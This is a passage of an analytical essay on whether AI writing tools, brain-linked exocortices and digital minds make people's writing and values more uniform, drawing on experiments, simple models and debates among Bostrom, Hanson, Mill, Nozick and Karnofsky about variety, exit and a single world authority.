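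These effects are moderate, and the evidence for them is weaker than the significance tests suggest, because the tests treat thousands of comparisons among 118 people's texts as independent. The study also provides little evidence about whether the AI changed people's preferences. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians who wrote alone and 5 of the 36 who wrote with AI, almost the same proportion.

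A larger experiment suggests that the stage at which people use AI affects how varied their ideas are. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class, each with a short explanation. Some had no AI, some received AI suggestions for both parts, and others had to invent the metaphor themselves before the AI suggested explanations. The table shows each metaphor's average similarity to the centre of all the others on the same topic in the same group. Lower numbers mean more variety.

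| Help from AI | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphor and explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

In Dong and Yakura's study, people's metaphors became more alike when an AI supplied them. When the AI supplied only the explanations, the metaphors' similarity hardly changed, which is less surprising given that the AI had no part in writing them. But when the comparison included the explanations, the texts of people who got only explanations from the AI were also more alike than those of people without AI. People can keep their ideas varied by coming up with them before consulting an AI, but their prose may still become more alike.

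They have little personal reason to do so. Independent judges rated the metaphors on a 100-point scale without knowing who had used AI. Native speakers who received AI ideas scored about five points higher for originality. Non-native speakers' gain in originality was too small to distinguish from chance, but both groups gained three to four points for aptness and explanation. Each writer can therefore benefit from a tool that makes the whole collection less varied.

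Other arrangements may preserve more variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one on mathematics and one on essay writing, with 562 participants in all. AI help improved the essays, and writers with two assistants in different roles kept more variety in their ideas than writers with one general assistant. The two assistants were also different models, so the result could come from the roles, the models or both.

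Working alongside AI can increase variety. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people searching for good solutions in groups made more unique guesses when some group members were AI agents. These agents made their own guesses as participants, rather than acting as assistants offering words for everyone to adopt.

### How alike the AI systems are

Using several AI systems would help less if they all gave the same answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

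Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to different requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, and said it was not a matched baseline. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will be similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and that 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was still some convergence, but much less than first appeared.

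It is also unclear whether people's answers would be more varied. Neither study measured human answers to the same requests, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Still, the models' answers were very concentrated. In a new sample from 15 models, 85% of the answers that settled on one metaphor used a river. Even if every other answer had been unique, the effective number of types would have been below 1.4.

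### When longer texts look more alike

Studies of whole websites can find convergence where there is none. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one common type of embedding, the same comments had an average similarity of 0.904 when cut to ten words and 0.968 when cut to 150.

The same fault made answers on two technical sites of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, seem to become much more alike after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The answers had grown longer, from an average of 103 words to 109 on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. When Liu and Shu replaced each answer with a random one of about the same length, the apparent convergence was just as large. After correcting for length, they found no sign in 575,000 answers from eight sites that the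 technical sites had become more uniform.

Their criticism does not overturn the results of the controlled experiments. They reanalysed a study by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which people who received a story idea from AI wrote more similar stories, and the effect remained at 0.29–0.50 standard deviations with three kinds of embedding. They also reviewed 31 studies and judged 6 of the 12 that compared different time periods to be at risk of this kind of error, against 4 of the other 19. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the texts were of similar length in every group. We can therefore be fairly confident that AI suggestions make people's writing more alike in experiments, but much less sure that AI has made public discussion more uniform.

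### Feedback between users and models

Convergence could last longer if AI systems learned from the people they influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who each collect evidence about some quantity and tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as new evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI earlier.

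Let the group consist of the AI and N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. If the factor is above 1, this recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. In practice, people would probably give less weight to an opinion drawn from a larger crowd, and some would check the facts elsewhere.

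Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who consulted an AI about four controversial topics, and each time the group moved to an extreme position. This is weak evidence about real people, because one small language model played all 100 simulated people and they received no outside evidence.

Records of 167,062 people using ChatGPT's models over a year show that the moral, political and religious ideas in their messages became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users. On the researchers' main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of three model updates. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

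### From similar essays to similar values

The study by Agarwal and colleagues shows that writing can converge in a group whose values remain far apart. After the writing tasks, the researchers surveyed participants on ten basic values, and the Indians and Americans differed on eight. They used the survey to confirm that the two groups had different cultures, and did not report whether AI had changed anyone's answers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, in which language models made writing more uniform while its core content stayed the same.

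*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports randomised trials in which using a language model influenced the views and judgements people expressed, as well as their style. But people may have accepted a sentence for convenience without believing it. To show that values had changed, researchers would have to question people again weeks later, without the AI, and preferably watch what they did.

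Autocomplete also leaves people more freedom than an exocortex would. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw and usually dismissed the others within half a second, mostly by continuing to type. An exocortex would help form a thought before the person was aware of it, so there would be no visible suggestion to ignore. The writing experiments may therefore understate what a brain link could do. But an exocortex that learned from one person's brain might be far more personal than a chatbot that gives everyone similar advice.

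### Independent suppliers and the power to change the system

Whether shared tools make people's judgements more alike depends mainly on how many independent suppliers there are. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) calls reliance on one underlying model "algorithmic monoculture" and cites earlier work in which this led to correlated errors. The formula for shared errors shows why counting companies is not enough. The table assumes a very large population, equally popular suppliers, and a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of people with the same supplier. The last column adds a correlation of 0.05 between the errors of people with different suppliers, which could arise if the suppliers trained their systems on much the same data.

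| Suppliers | Equivalent independent people, if suppliers' errors are unrelated | If suppliers also share some errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 5 | 50 | 17 |
| 20 | 200 | 19 |

With shared errors, adding more suppliers could never raise the total above 20. The correlations are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for moral judgements. Dong and Yakura argue that spreading users across today's providers would not restore lost variety. Part of their evidence is that when they asked three families of models to imitate the human writers in their study, each family's metaphors were less varied than the humans'. But each set of metaphors came from a single family, so the comparison does not show how varied a mixture of families would be.

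Separate suppliers would also split the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe. Each supplier's users might still settle on a false belief, but they would probably settle on different ones, and the disagreement could alert them to a mistake. If suppliers trained their models on one another's output, the loops would rejoin.

Users also need to be able to change the system they have. The people in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could reject a suggestion but could not tell the autocomplete that they were Indian. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking models to avoid clichés or the most obvious answer cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, non-native speakers who chose to work with the AI in their own language produced slightly more varied metaphors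 than those who used English.

Both points would matter more with an exocortex. Sotala and Valpola suggest a standard interface that would let strangers connect their exocortices immediately, much as a shared language lets them talk. Different companies could use the same standard, as they do with email, but one company could come to control the standard, as could happen with the standard modules in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. That company might then change millions of people's thinking with one update. Leaving it would be harder than switching chatbots, which a writer can do in a minute. Someone whose memories had moved onto an exocortex could leave its supplier only if the memories could move too, and would have to make that decision partly with the device itself.

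## How the same technologies could increase variety, and what variety is worth

Many transhumanists expect technology as a whole to make people and societies far more varied than they are now, although shared software may make people think more alike. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), Bostrom compares us with chimpanzees, whose brains cannot grasp human ambitions, philosophies or friendships. He thinks human brains have similar limits, and that the thoughts, feelings and activities open to us are probably a tiny part of what is possible.

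### A larger range of possible lives

Colour vision illustrates how much a new capacity could enlarge that range. Most people have three types of colour-sensitive cell in the eye. By a common rough estimate, each type can distinguish about 100 levels of light, so the three together allow about a million colours (100 × 100 × 100). A fourth type, which many birds have, would allow about 100 million. New senses or emotions might likewise multiply the experiences a mind could have.

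Larger populations could also support rarer ways of life. If a community needs 10,000 members to keep up its own schools and literature, it has to attract at least one person in 800,000 in a world of eight billion. Among a trillion digital minds, one in 100 million would be enough. Extinct ways of life might also become possible to revive. An unrecorded language is lost when its last speaker dies, but somebody could store a digital mind that spoke it and run that mind again centuries later.

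Developers may be able to make new kinds of digital mind quickly, since they can retrain an existing AI without waiting for a child to grow up. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that different groups may handle the arrival of digital minds differently and so develop different cultures. But he expects cheap travel and communication to keep pushing towards a single world culture, and he fears that humans will control digital minds too tightly for them to form their own norms.

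Making more kinds of lives possible does not guarantee that lives will actually become more varied. When language models wrote metaphors for time, most of the metaphors used a river, though the models could have chosen almost anything. Someone also has to pay for unusual minds, and employers who copy their most productive workers have little reason to. There is also an ethical limit, because a newly created mind, unlike an adult who joins a commune, has not agreed to test a way of life that might be unbearable.

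New experiences don't have to bring new moral convictions either. Bostrom borrows the philosopher David Lewis's idea that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly. People may therefore already value some experiences that they cannot yet have or imagine, and could explore new ways of living without giving up their current values. This makes the proposal more attractive to cautious people, and it means that people could differ enormously in their senses and abilities and still share much the same morality.

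### Morphological freedom

The philosopher Max More may have coined the term "morphological freedom" in 1993. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), he meant the ability to alter one's body at will with technologies such as surgery, genetic engineering and uploading. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, argues that it is a right that follows from more familiar ones. In his argument, people have a right to live and to seek happiness, which they cannot do without freedom, and freedom means little to someone who does not control their own body. Since people disagree about what happiness is, some will need to change their bodies to pursue it. The right is negative, meaning that nobody may force a change on you or prevent one, but nobody has to help you make one.

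Sandberg expects this freedom to increase diversity. Some people will try any new way of expressing themselves, whatever the risk or disapproval. Others will refuse, and they will stand out more as a change becomes more popular. But he is describing a society that already values diversity and admires its dissenters. The same right might produce millions of similar faces in a society that prizes conformity.

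Sandberg's strongest argument is that individuals who choose badly mostly harm themselves, whereas a central authority spreads its errors across a whole society. For example, Bostrom recounts that officials forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under American eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963. Sandberg imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, including those who regard their disability as part of who they are. A ban on compulsory treatment would not fully protect them, because the official could still denounce them as a waste of public money. Sandberg therefore also wants a tolerant public and laws against discrimination. These additions are sensible, but they go beyond a right to be left alone because they require other people to act.

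Sandberg sets aside a few hard cases, including deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. Those changes matter most for lock-in, because a person could use morphological freedom to become someone who never wants to use it again.

### Many communities and a right to leave

Nozick had a similar hope for whole societies. The last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes a framework in which people can form whatever communities they like, recruit members and leave when they wish. He did not believe that one society could be best for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls the framework a discovery procedure, because communities that suit their members will survive and be imitated, while others will lose members and have to change. Nozick asks us to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and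 to consider whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us.

A way of life can survive without majority support under such a framework. About 6% of Israeli adults lived in kibbutzim, socialist communities that anyone could leave, when Nozick wrote about them in 1978. He suspected that some socialists wanted to impose their ideal on everyone because they sensed that too few would volunteer.

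The framework's main problem is people who want to impose their ideal on others, since somebody has to stop them. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Nozick equated the framework with a minimal state, but the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies that the two are equivalent. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a world of small, diverse nations under a global body called UniGov. Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes UniGov's only task as making every society respect the right of exit. But a body strong enough to do that could also impose its own ideal, and a narrow mandate restrains it only if someone can enforce the mandate.

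Leaving would be harder to guarantee for digital people. They need a computer to run on, and whoever owns it could pause them before they asked to go. The owner could also let a woman leave but keep a copy of her captive. An enforcer would have to inspect the computers. Even perfect enforcement would not help minds designed to be unable to want to leave.

Exit can also make communities more alike. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that paying people to found unusual communities would add little variety, because unless the communities were very insular, their children would join the surrounding culture. A right to leave protects people from bad communities, but it cannot preserve a good one if its young people prefer to live elsewhere. Communities may also converge because they face the same problems. *Cyber-Libertarian Exit* (2025) argues that all online communities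 above a moderate size tend to develop a bureaucracy for moderating content.

### Settlements light-years apart

Distance would make leaving and conversation much slower. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* says transhumanists typically hope for new places to live, including virtual worlds and space colonies. A reader on Overcoming Bias suggested that settling other stars would break up a world culture, because it could not hold together when messages take years to arrive. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so a reply to a question sent there would take more than eight years.

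A simple model gives an idea of how far apart such settlements might grow. Suppose a society's average opinion on some question drifts at random, typically by 0.1 standard deviations in a decade. Random drift grows with the square root of time. Suppose also that a settlement d light-years away tries to stay in step by always adopting the latest opinion it has heard from Earth. That opinion will be d years old, so the typical gap is

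gap = 0.1 × √(d/10)

standard deviations. At the nearest star this is about 0.06, which nobody would notice. At 10,000 light-years it is about 3, so the average settler would hold a view that almost nobody on Earth shared. If digital people on Earth thought a thousand times as fast as humans and their opinions drifted a thousand times as fast, even the nearest settlement would typically be about 2 standard deviations away.

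The model depends entirely on drift. If an institution used stored minds and error correction to stop its values drifting, the gap would be zero at any distance. It could also send the same founders to every star. Distance can preserve differences, especially if a star system is easy to defend, but it does not create them. A thousand groups that left with different values would produce far more lasting variety than a thousand copies of one government.

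### What the enhanced might do to everyone else

Differences in ability can also be differences in power. Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, recounts that when *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals in 2004 which idea most threatened human welfare, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. In his own *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama asked what rights enhanced people would claim, and what rights they would have compared with those left behind. He thought people in the poorest countries would probably be unable to get the technology at all.

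*In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues for a concept of dignity broad enough to include posthumans as well as humans. Sandberg argues that an enhancement only the rich can afford at first need not stay that way, because technologies usually get cheaper relative to wages and now spread in much less time than a human generation.

Sandberg's reply works well for something people need only once, such as a vaccine, but less well if the leaders keep improving. If each enhancement takes 20 years to reach everyone and the leaders' abilities double every 10 years, everyone else will always have a quarter of the leaders' abilities, even though they eventually get every enhancement. Bostrom's concept of dignity gives the strong a reason to treat the weak well, but only if the strong care about dignity. Thomas Hobbes thought people were roughly equal because even the weakest could kill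 the strongest, by stealth or with help from others, but enhancement could end that equality.

Domination would also threaten variety. The Europeans who conquered the Americas had better weapons and brought new diseases, but their minds were no more capable than those of the people they conquered. Hundreds of languages have disappeared since. Large differences in ability might therefore leave fewer cultures. The risk is smaller if groups become good at different things and need one another.

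### Hanson on the world monoculture

Hanson believes that humanity has already lost most of its cultural variety. In a passage quoted in Nothing Human, he writes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture among the world's elites. Overcoming Bias' *Our Eight Great Contests* attributes the shift to national cultures to stronger states, and the shift to a single elite culture to travel, talk and trade. By "culture" Hanson means norms and signs of status that people can hardly change unless those around them change too, such as how many children a respectable couple should have. He does not mean music or technology, which still vary a great deal.

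He thinks that such norms improve mainly when some cultures thrive and others die out. This requires many cultures and strong selection between them. He sees too little of either, since peace and wealth now keep nearly every culture alive, and he sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign that norms are getting worse. Digital minds could restore strong selection if competition drove their wages down to subsistence, because their cultures could then fail as easily as our ancestors' cultures did.

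The best test of the monoculture claim comes from the World Values Survey. Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift* discusses an analysis of 40 questions that more than 400,000 people in 76 countries answered between 1981 and 2022. Overall, the countries' values moved apart. The spread between national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. From each country's first survey to its latest, the share of people who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

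Rich Western countries changed most, while opinion on such matters in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. This contradicts the idea that the whole world is adopting Western values. Hanson calls the result mildly good news but still thinks variety is far too low. He also suspects that elites everywhere are closer to Western opinion than their compatriots are, and that their compatriots will eventually follow them. The survey reports only national averages, so to test this, researchers would have to compare elites across countries and check whether their compatriots follow them.

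The analysis also found that values had become more uniform within countries, at least in the rich West. A wider spread between national averages therefore does not mean that individuals have become more varied overall. As an invented example, suppose 90% of the variance in an opinion lies within countries and 10% between them. If the variance within countries fell by 5% and the variance between them rose by 40%, the total variance would fall by 0.5%.

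Several readers of Overcoming Bias thought that the trend towards uniformity had already peaked. They pointed to the rise of China and to the rules and filters that are splitting the internet into separate parts. One said that Catholic Europe was fairly uniform until printing and the Reformation divided it. Hanson accepted that such trends fluctuate but thought the centuries-long movement towards integration was unmistakable. He is probably right about the period since 1500, when many small societies came under the rule of a few empires, but he gives no measure of how much the norms of neighbouring peasant villages differed.

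Other evidence of sameness concerns things that Hanson excludes. Leek (2026), in *Temperature Zero for Culture*, used data on London shopping streets, hit songs and films to argue that everything is starting to look alike. But people with similar shops and entertainment can still disagree about moral questions such as divorce.

In *Cultural Evolution*, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) found that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are still more culturally diverse today, although shared surroundings and social norms have made people more alike. If digital societies behave similarly, a civilisation descended from a few hundred uploads could remain less varied than ours long after its members had begun to differ from one another.

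### Experiments in living

Hanson values variety because selection needs something to select from. John Stuart Mill gave a more general reason in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a silenced opinion may be true or partly true, since nobody is infallible, and that even a true opinion becomes something people repeat without understanding when nobody has to defend it. Mill applied the same reasoning to conduct, and wanted people to try different "experiments of living" so that everyone could see how each turned out. He also thought that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all.

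An experiment is useful only if people can learn from it. Outsiders must be able to see how a community's members fare, and the members must be able to judge for themselves, so people couldn't learn much from a community whose designers had made every member content. Nozick seems to have expected people to choose communities of others like themselves, which creates another difficulty. If there were a thousand such communities of equal size, each with a different type of member, the effective number of types would be 1,000 for the whole world but only 1 within each community, and most people would rarely meet anyone who disagreed with them.

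Variety can also serve as insurance. Tan argues in *The sterile society* (2026) that competition makes organisations pursue measurable stand-ins for their real goals, which gradually removes variation they need to adapt later. Tan's examples range from pop culture to urban design. Immune genes are a clearer case than most of them because biologists know how a shared weakness lets a disease spread.

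### Groups that agree too early

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman examines how agreement can stop a group from learning, starting with the example of stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Two Australian doctors revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

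In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods, use whichever they think is better, and update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If everyone wrongly concludes that a method is worse, nobody tries it again, so nobody discovers the mistake. In one round of a simplified version, an old treatment works half the time, and a new one works 60% of the time, but the research groups know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%. Each group starts out 60% confident that the new treatment is better and tries it on ten patients. By Bayes' rule, every success multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5 and every failure divides them by 1.5. A group relying only on its own results therefore gives up on the new treatment if it sees four or fewer successes, which has a 17% chance of happening.

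| Number of groups | Chance that all give up if they share every result | Chance that all give up if each relies on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 13% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 0.013% |
| 10 | 1.7% | about 1 in 60 million |

A group that shares with four others has a 5.7% chance of being wrong, compared with 17% for a group on its own. But groups that share are either all right or all wrong. If they work separately at first, at least one will almost certainly carry on, and it can later persuade the others. In Zollman's simulations, scientists with fewer connections similarly found the truth more often but took longer.

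Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that this result holds mainly for hard problems, where the methods differ little and each scientist has little data. Moral questions may well be hard in this way, but nobody can count a moral principle's successes the way one can count cured patients. Zollman also found that diversity can last too long. Either limited communication or very stubborn beliefs could keep a promising method in use, but with both, the scientists never agreed on the truth. Distant settlements that had each made their values permanent would meet both conditions.

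### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different reason for caring about variety. He argued that if something valuable exists, we have reason to keep that particular thing, even if we could replace it with something slightly better. Someone who loves a painting would not swap it for another just because the other was slightly more beautiful. Cohen thought other reasons could outweigh this one, and he did not extend it to injustice, which he wanted to abolish.

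Cohen's argument is a much better reason to protect a dying language than the amount of variety is. About 7,000 languages exist, but a few have so many speakers that the effective number, on rough figures for native speakers, is only about 35. If the 3,000 smallest languages disappeared, that number would barely change. On Cohen's view, each loss would still matter, and inventing 3,000 new languages would not make up for it. The same reasoning applies to unenhanced humans. A future full of brilliant new minds could still be worse in one respect if nobody lived a human life any more.

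### When agreement is an improvement

In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world. Mauritania, the last country to abolish it, did so in 1981. The world's laws on slavery now vary far less, and they are much better for it. Mill would have agreed, since he thought nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery. People can still argue for slavery, which is all his case for free discussion requires.

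One of Hanson's critics on Overcoming Bias claimed that the loss of older cultures was mostly good because so many were cruel and superstitious. Conquerors have often said much the same about the people they conquered, so it matters how a culture disappeared. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled wherever they could, which is strong evidence against slavery from the people who knew it best. But when a school beats children for speaking their parents' language, the language's decline shows only that the school had more power.

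People may also defend today's variety only because they are used to it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord proposed asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is best. Otherwise, we should suspect that they are biased towards the present state. For example, someone who objects that enhancement would make people's abilities too varied should say whether they would like abilities to be more alike than they are now.

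Bostrom and Ord accept that there may be a good explanation. Evolution may have set a quantity near its best level, or the change itself may be disruptive or risky. To account for the disruption and risk, they add a second test. In it, a pollutant is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors prevent the loss with a lasting treatment. The pollutant later disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody intervenes. Anyone who would not bring it back down apparently doesn't think the old level was best.

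Cohen can answer the reversal test because he claimed only that these particular languages are worth keeping, not that the world has the right number of them. The test also works poorly for values. A person who judges by her present values will think most changes to them are bad, in whichever direction, and this is not necessarily a bias towards whatever exists. Blackford observes in *Destiny and Desire* that radical enhancement would also change the standards by which people later judged it. Disapproval beforehand and approval afterwards are therefore both weak evidence of whether the change was good.

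### Which kinds of variety deserve protection

These arguments support different kinds of variety, and none of them supports having as many types as possible.

| Argument | Variety it supports | Variety it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's wider range of lives | New senses, emotions and kinds of thought | Moral disagreement |
| Mill's experiments | Ways of life that others can observe and members can leave | Communities that trap their members or design them to be content |
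| Zollman's model | Different beliefs and methods while a question is open | Disagreement that no evidence could end |
| Insurance against shared weaknesses | Different immune genes, skills and institutions | Differences that protect nobody |
| Cohen's conservatism | Valuable languages, cultures and forms of life that exist now | New kinds of minds, and unjust customs |

The main argument for genetic variety is that it serves as insurance, while the main arguments for cognitive variety come from Bostrom, Mill and Zollman. The main argument for moral variety is that our moral views may be wrong, so it is strongest on questions where thoughtful people still disagree and weak on a question like slavery. That argument doesn't require keeping every practice alive, because people can correct a moral mistake as long as some of them can doubt it and are free to say so.

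The arguments conflict most over cultural variety. If the young people of a small community learn a world language and move away, Mill would defend their freedom to go, and Nozick would treat their departure as evidence of what suits them. Cohen would see a loss, even if they were all better off. Paying for schools, books and broadcasting in the old language would reduce that loss without stopping anyone from leaving.

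## A single controlling power or open competition

A country that pays to keep an old language alive, or gives its workers long holidays, has less to spend on factories and weapons. Rich countries can usually afford this, but they might not be able to if they had to compete with copied minds that did nothing but work. Some writers conclude that only a global authority could protect things people value that don't help them compete. But any authority strong enough to do this could also make one set of values permanent.

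Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a world government, a dominant machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone helps to enforce.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom made the case in the 2004 paper that described the mindless outsourcers and the joyless workers. He did not know whether competition would lead to either outcome, but asked what people could do if it were going to. They could try to stop the dangerous types of mind from appearing, or they could change the conditions that let them multiply.

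Bostrom thought the first approach was hopeless. Minds can change type as they learn, so preventing new types might require a society that banned experiments and never reorganised itself. Anyone already willing to give up everything else to multiply would also have to disappear, and he saw no practical and ethical way to bring that about.

Changing the conditions of success is less drastic than it sounds, since laws and customs already affect who prospers and who has children. A society could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that still enjoy friendship, music and jokes. Bostrom preferred a tax to a ban because a tax would let people keep outsourcing the tasks where it helped most. He also saw no need to get rid of every mind without an inner life, because unconscious robots might enlarge the economy so much that people who enjoy life owned more in total, even if their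 share was smaller.

People who value such a life could try to protect it with their own money, but Bostrom doubted that this would be enough. More productive minds might rob them or get governments to pass unfair laws, and their descendants might want other things. Even if a million people wanted joyful minds to exist in the distant future, each might spend their money on something else because one contribution would make almost no difference.

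The authority has to cover the whole world, as a singleton would, because a country that taxed its most competitive minds would fall behind its rivals. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, but one grows 2% a year instead of 3% to protect its way of life. After a century it has 27% of their combined wealth, and after five centuries 0.8%. If everything happened a hundred times as fast, as it might among uploads, the fall to 0.8% would take five years. Bostrom added that a country that foresaw this might abandon its policy immediately.

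The slower country would still be about 20,000 times as rich as when it started. It would be in trouble only if its rival could take what it had, so the argument for a singleton is much weaker if defence is easy.

Bostrom and Shulman give another reason to want a strong authority. If wars and revolutions continued at their usual rate, but on the timescale of digital minds, nobody could expect to live through them all. With one upheaval per century and a society running a thousand times as fast as ours, a human would face 800 upheavals in 80 years.

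Bostrom thought a singleton could leave most people's lives alone and allow experiments, because it could always step in later. But he warned that creating one might make a permanent, worldwide tyranny more likely. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become world dictators tend more than others to be narcissistic, sadistic or psychopathic. A world dictator would also never have to listen to anyone who disagreed.

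### Hanson on regulators and mobs

According to Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill's book confuses two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid anything different, or competition in a stable world might gradually make the fittest values the most common. To prevent the second, MacAskill suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a company from dominating a market. He also wanted a long period of safe deliberation before any irreversible choice.

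Hanson objects that a body able to enforce all this could itself take over. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that "convergence will happen a lot faster" if central organisations or mobs regulate it. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they are sure their own values are best and fear those values would lose a fair contest.

Assadi describes Hanson's idea that national elites are merging into a single world elite, which could in time become a kind of world government without needing formal powers. For example, very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning. Voters would find it hard to remove such a government because its members would hold no common office.

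Hanson doesn't estimate how fast either process would be. His guess is plausible for biological humans, because a slightly fitter type takes thousands of years to spread among them. Among uploads copied once a month, such a type might spread in less than ten years, and few regulators work faster than that. His argument is therefore weakest for the world of uploads he predicted.

MacAskill calls this difficulty the lock-in paradox. People may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. A permanent rule protecting free speech leaves far more open than a permanent religion does, but somebody still has to enforce it.

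### Karnofsky's three futures

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky divides possible long-run futures into three. In "full discretionary lock-in", a government or coalition keeps whatever features of its society it likes for as long as it likes. In "predictable competitive dynamics", societies keep fighting for resources, and the most productive and aggressive minds end up populating most of the galaxy. Nobody chooses this future, but an observer could foresee it. In "true dynamism", important things remain free to change in unpredictable ways.

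Karnofsky suggests that true dynamism might require deliberate measures to prevent the other two futures and maintain some diversity or even randomness. If so, an open future would also need a powerful enforcer that is unable or unwilling to use its power for anything else.

He thinks technology could remove most of the things that have destabilized past regimes. Rulers would not have to die, governments could see nearly everything their subjects do, and a digital society would have little to fear from droughts or shortages. With fewer improvements left to make, governments might also see less reason to change anything. He considers rivalry between societies the source of change least likely to disappear.

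Hanson presses that point in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (Hanson, 2021). A regime that wants to stay in power for ever has to pay spies, and restricting news to keep rebels from organising also keeps useful news from its workers. Resetting a whole virtual society would be even more expensive, because the restored workers would know only how to do the jobs of an earlier time. Hanson compares a digital world with no useful work to an island where a billionaire pays people to act out a fantasy, and he knows of no billionaire who wants this enough to pay for even a tiny version. Societies that bore such costs would normally lose to societies that didn't. He does worry about two exceptions, a world government and a place that is far cheaper to defend than to attack.

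Karnofsky replied in the comments that a full reset was only an extreme example, and that software might reset people's loyalties but keep the results of their research. He also thought that a regime could make some things permanent without becoming much less competitive, since modern states with very different ideologies have been able to compete. Hanson answered that Karnofsky still had to show that one of the two exceptions was likely.

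How well a controlling regime withstands competition depends largely on whether control makes it poorer once or slows its growth. A regime that spends 5% of its output on surveillance but grows as fast as its rivals stays 5% poorer and could probably survive for a long time. A regime that loses a percentage point of growth each year ends up like the slower country in the earlier example. Deciding who rules may slow growth only a little, but deciding what people may think could slow it a lot, because researchers need to disagree. Even that effect would shrink as the world approached technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented. Rivalry may therefore prevent lock-in only while there is still much to discover.

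### A decisive lead or a binding treaty

Rivalry could also end much sooner if one side got far enough ahead. Karnofsky suggests that whoever automates research first, even by a few months, might gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress. If research ran a thousand times as fast as it does now, a three-month lead would equal 250 years of progress at today's pace.

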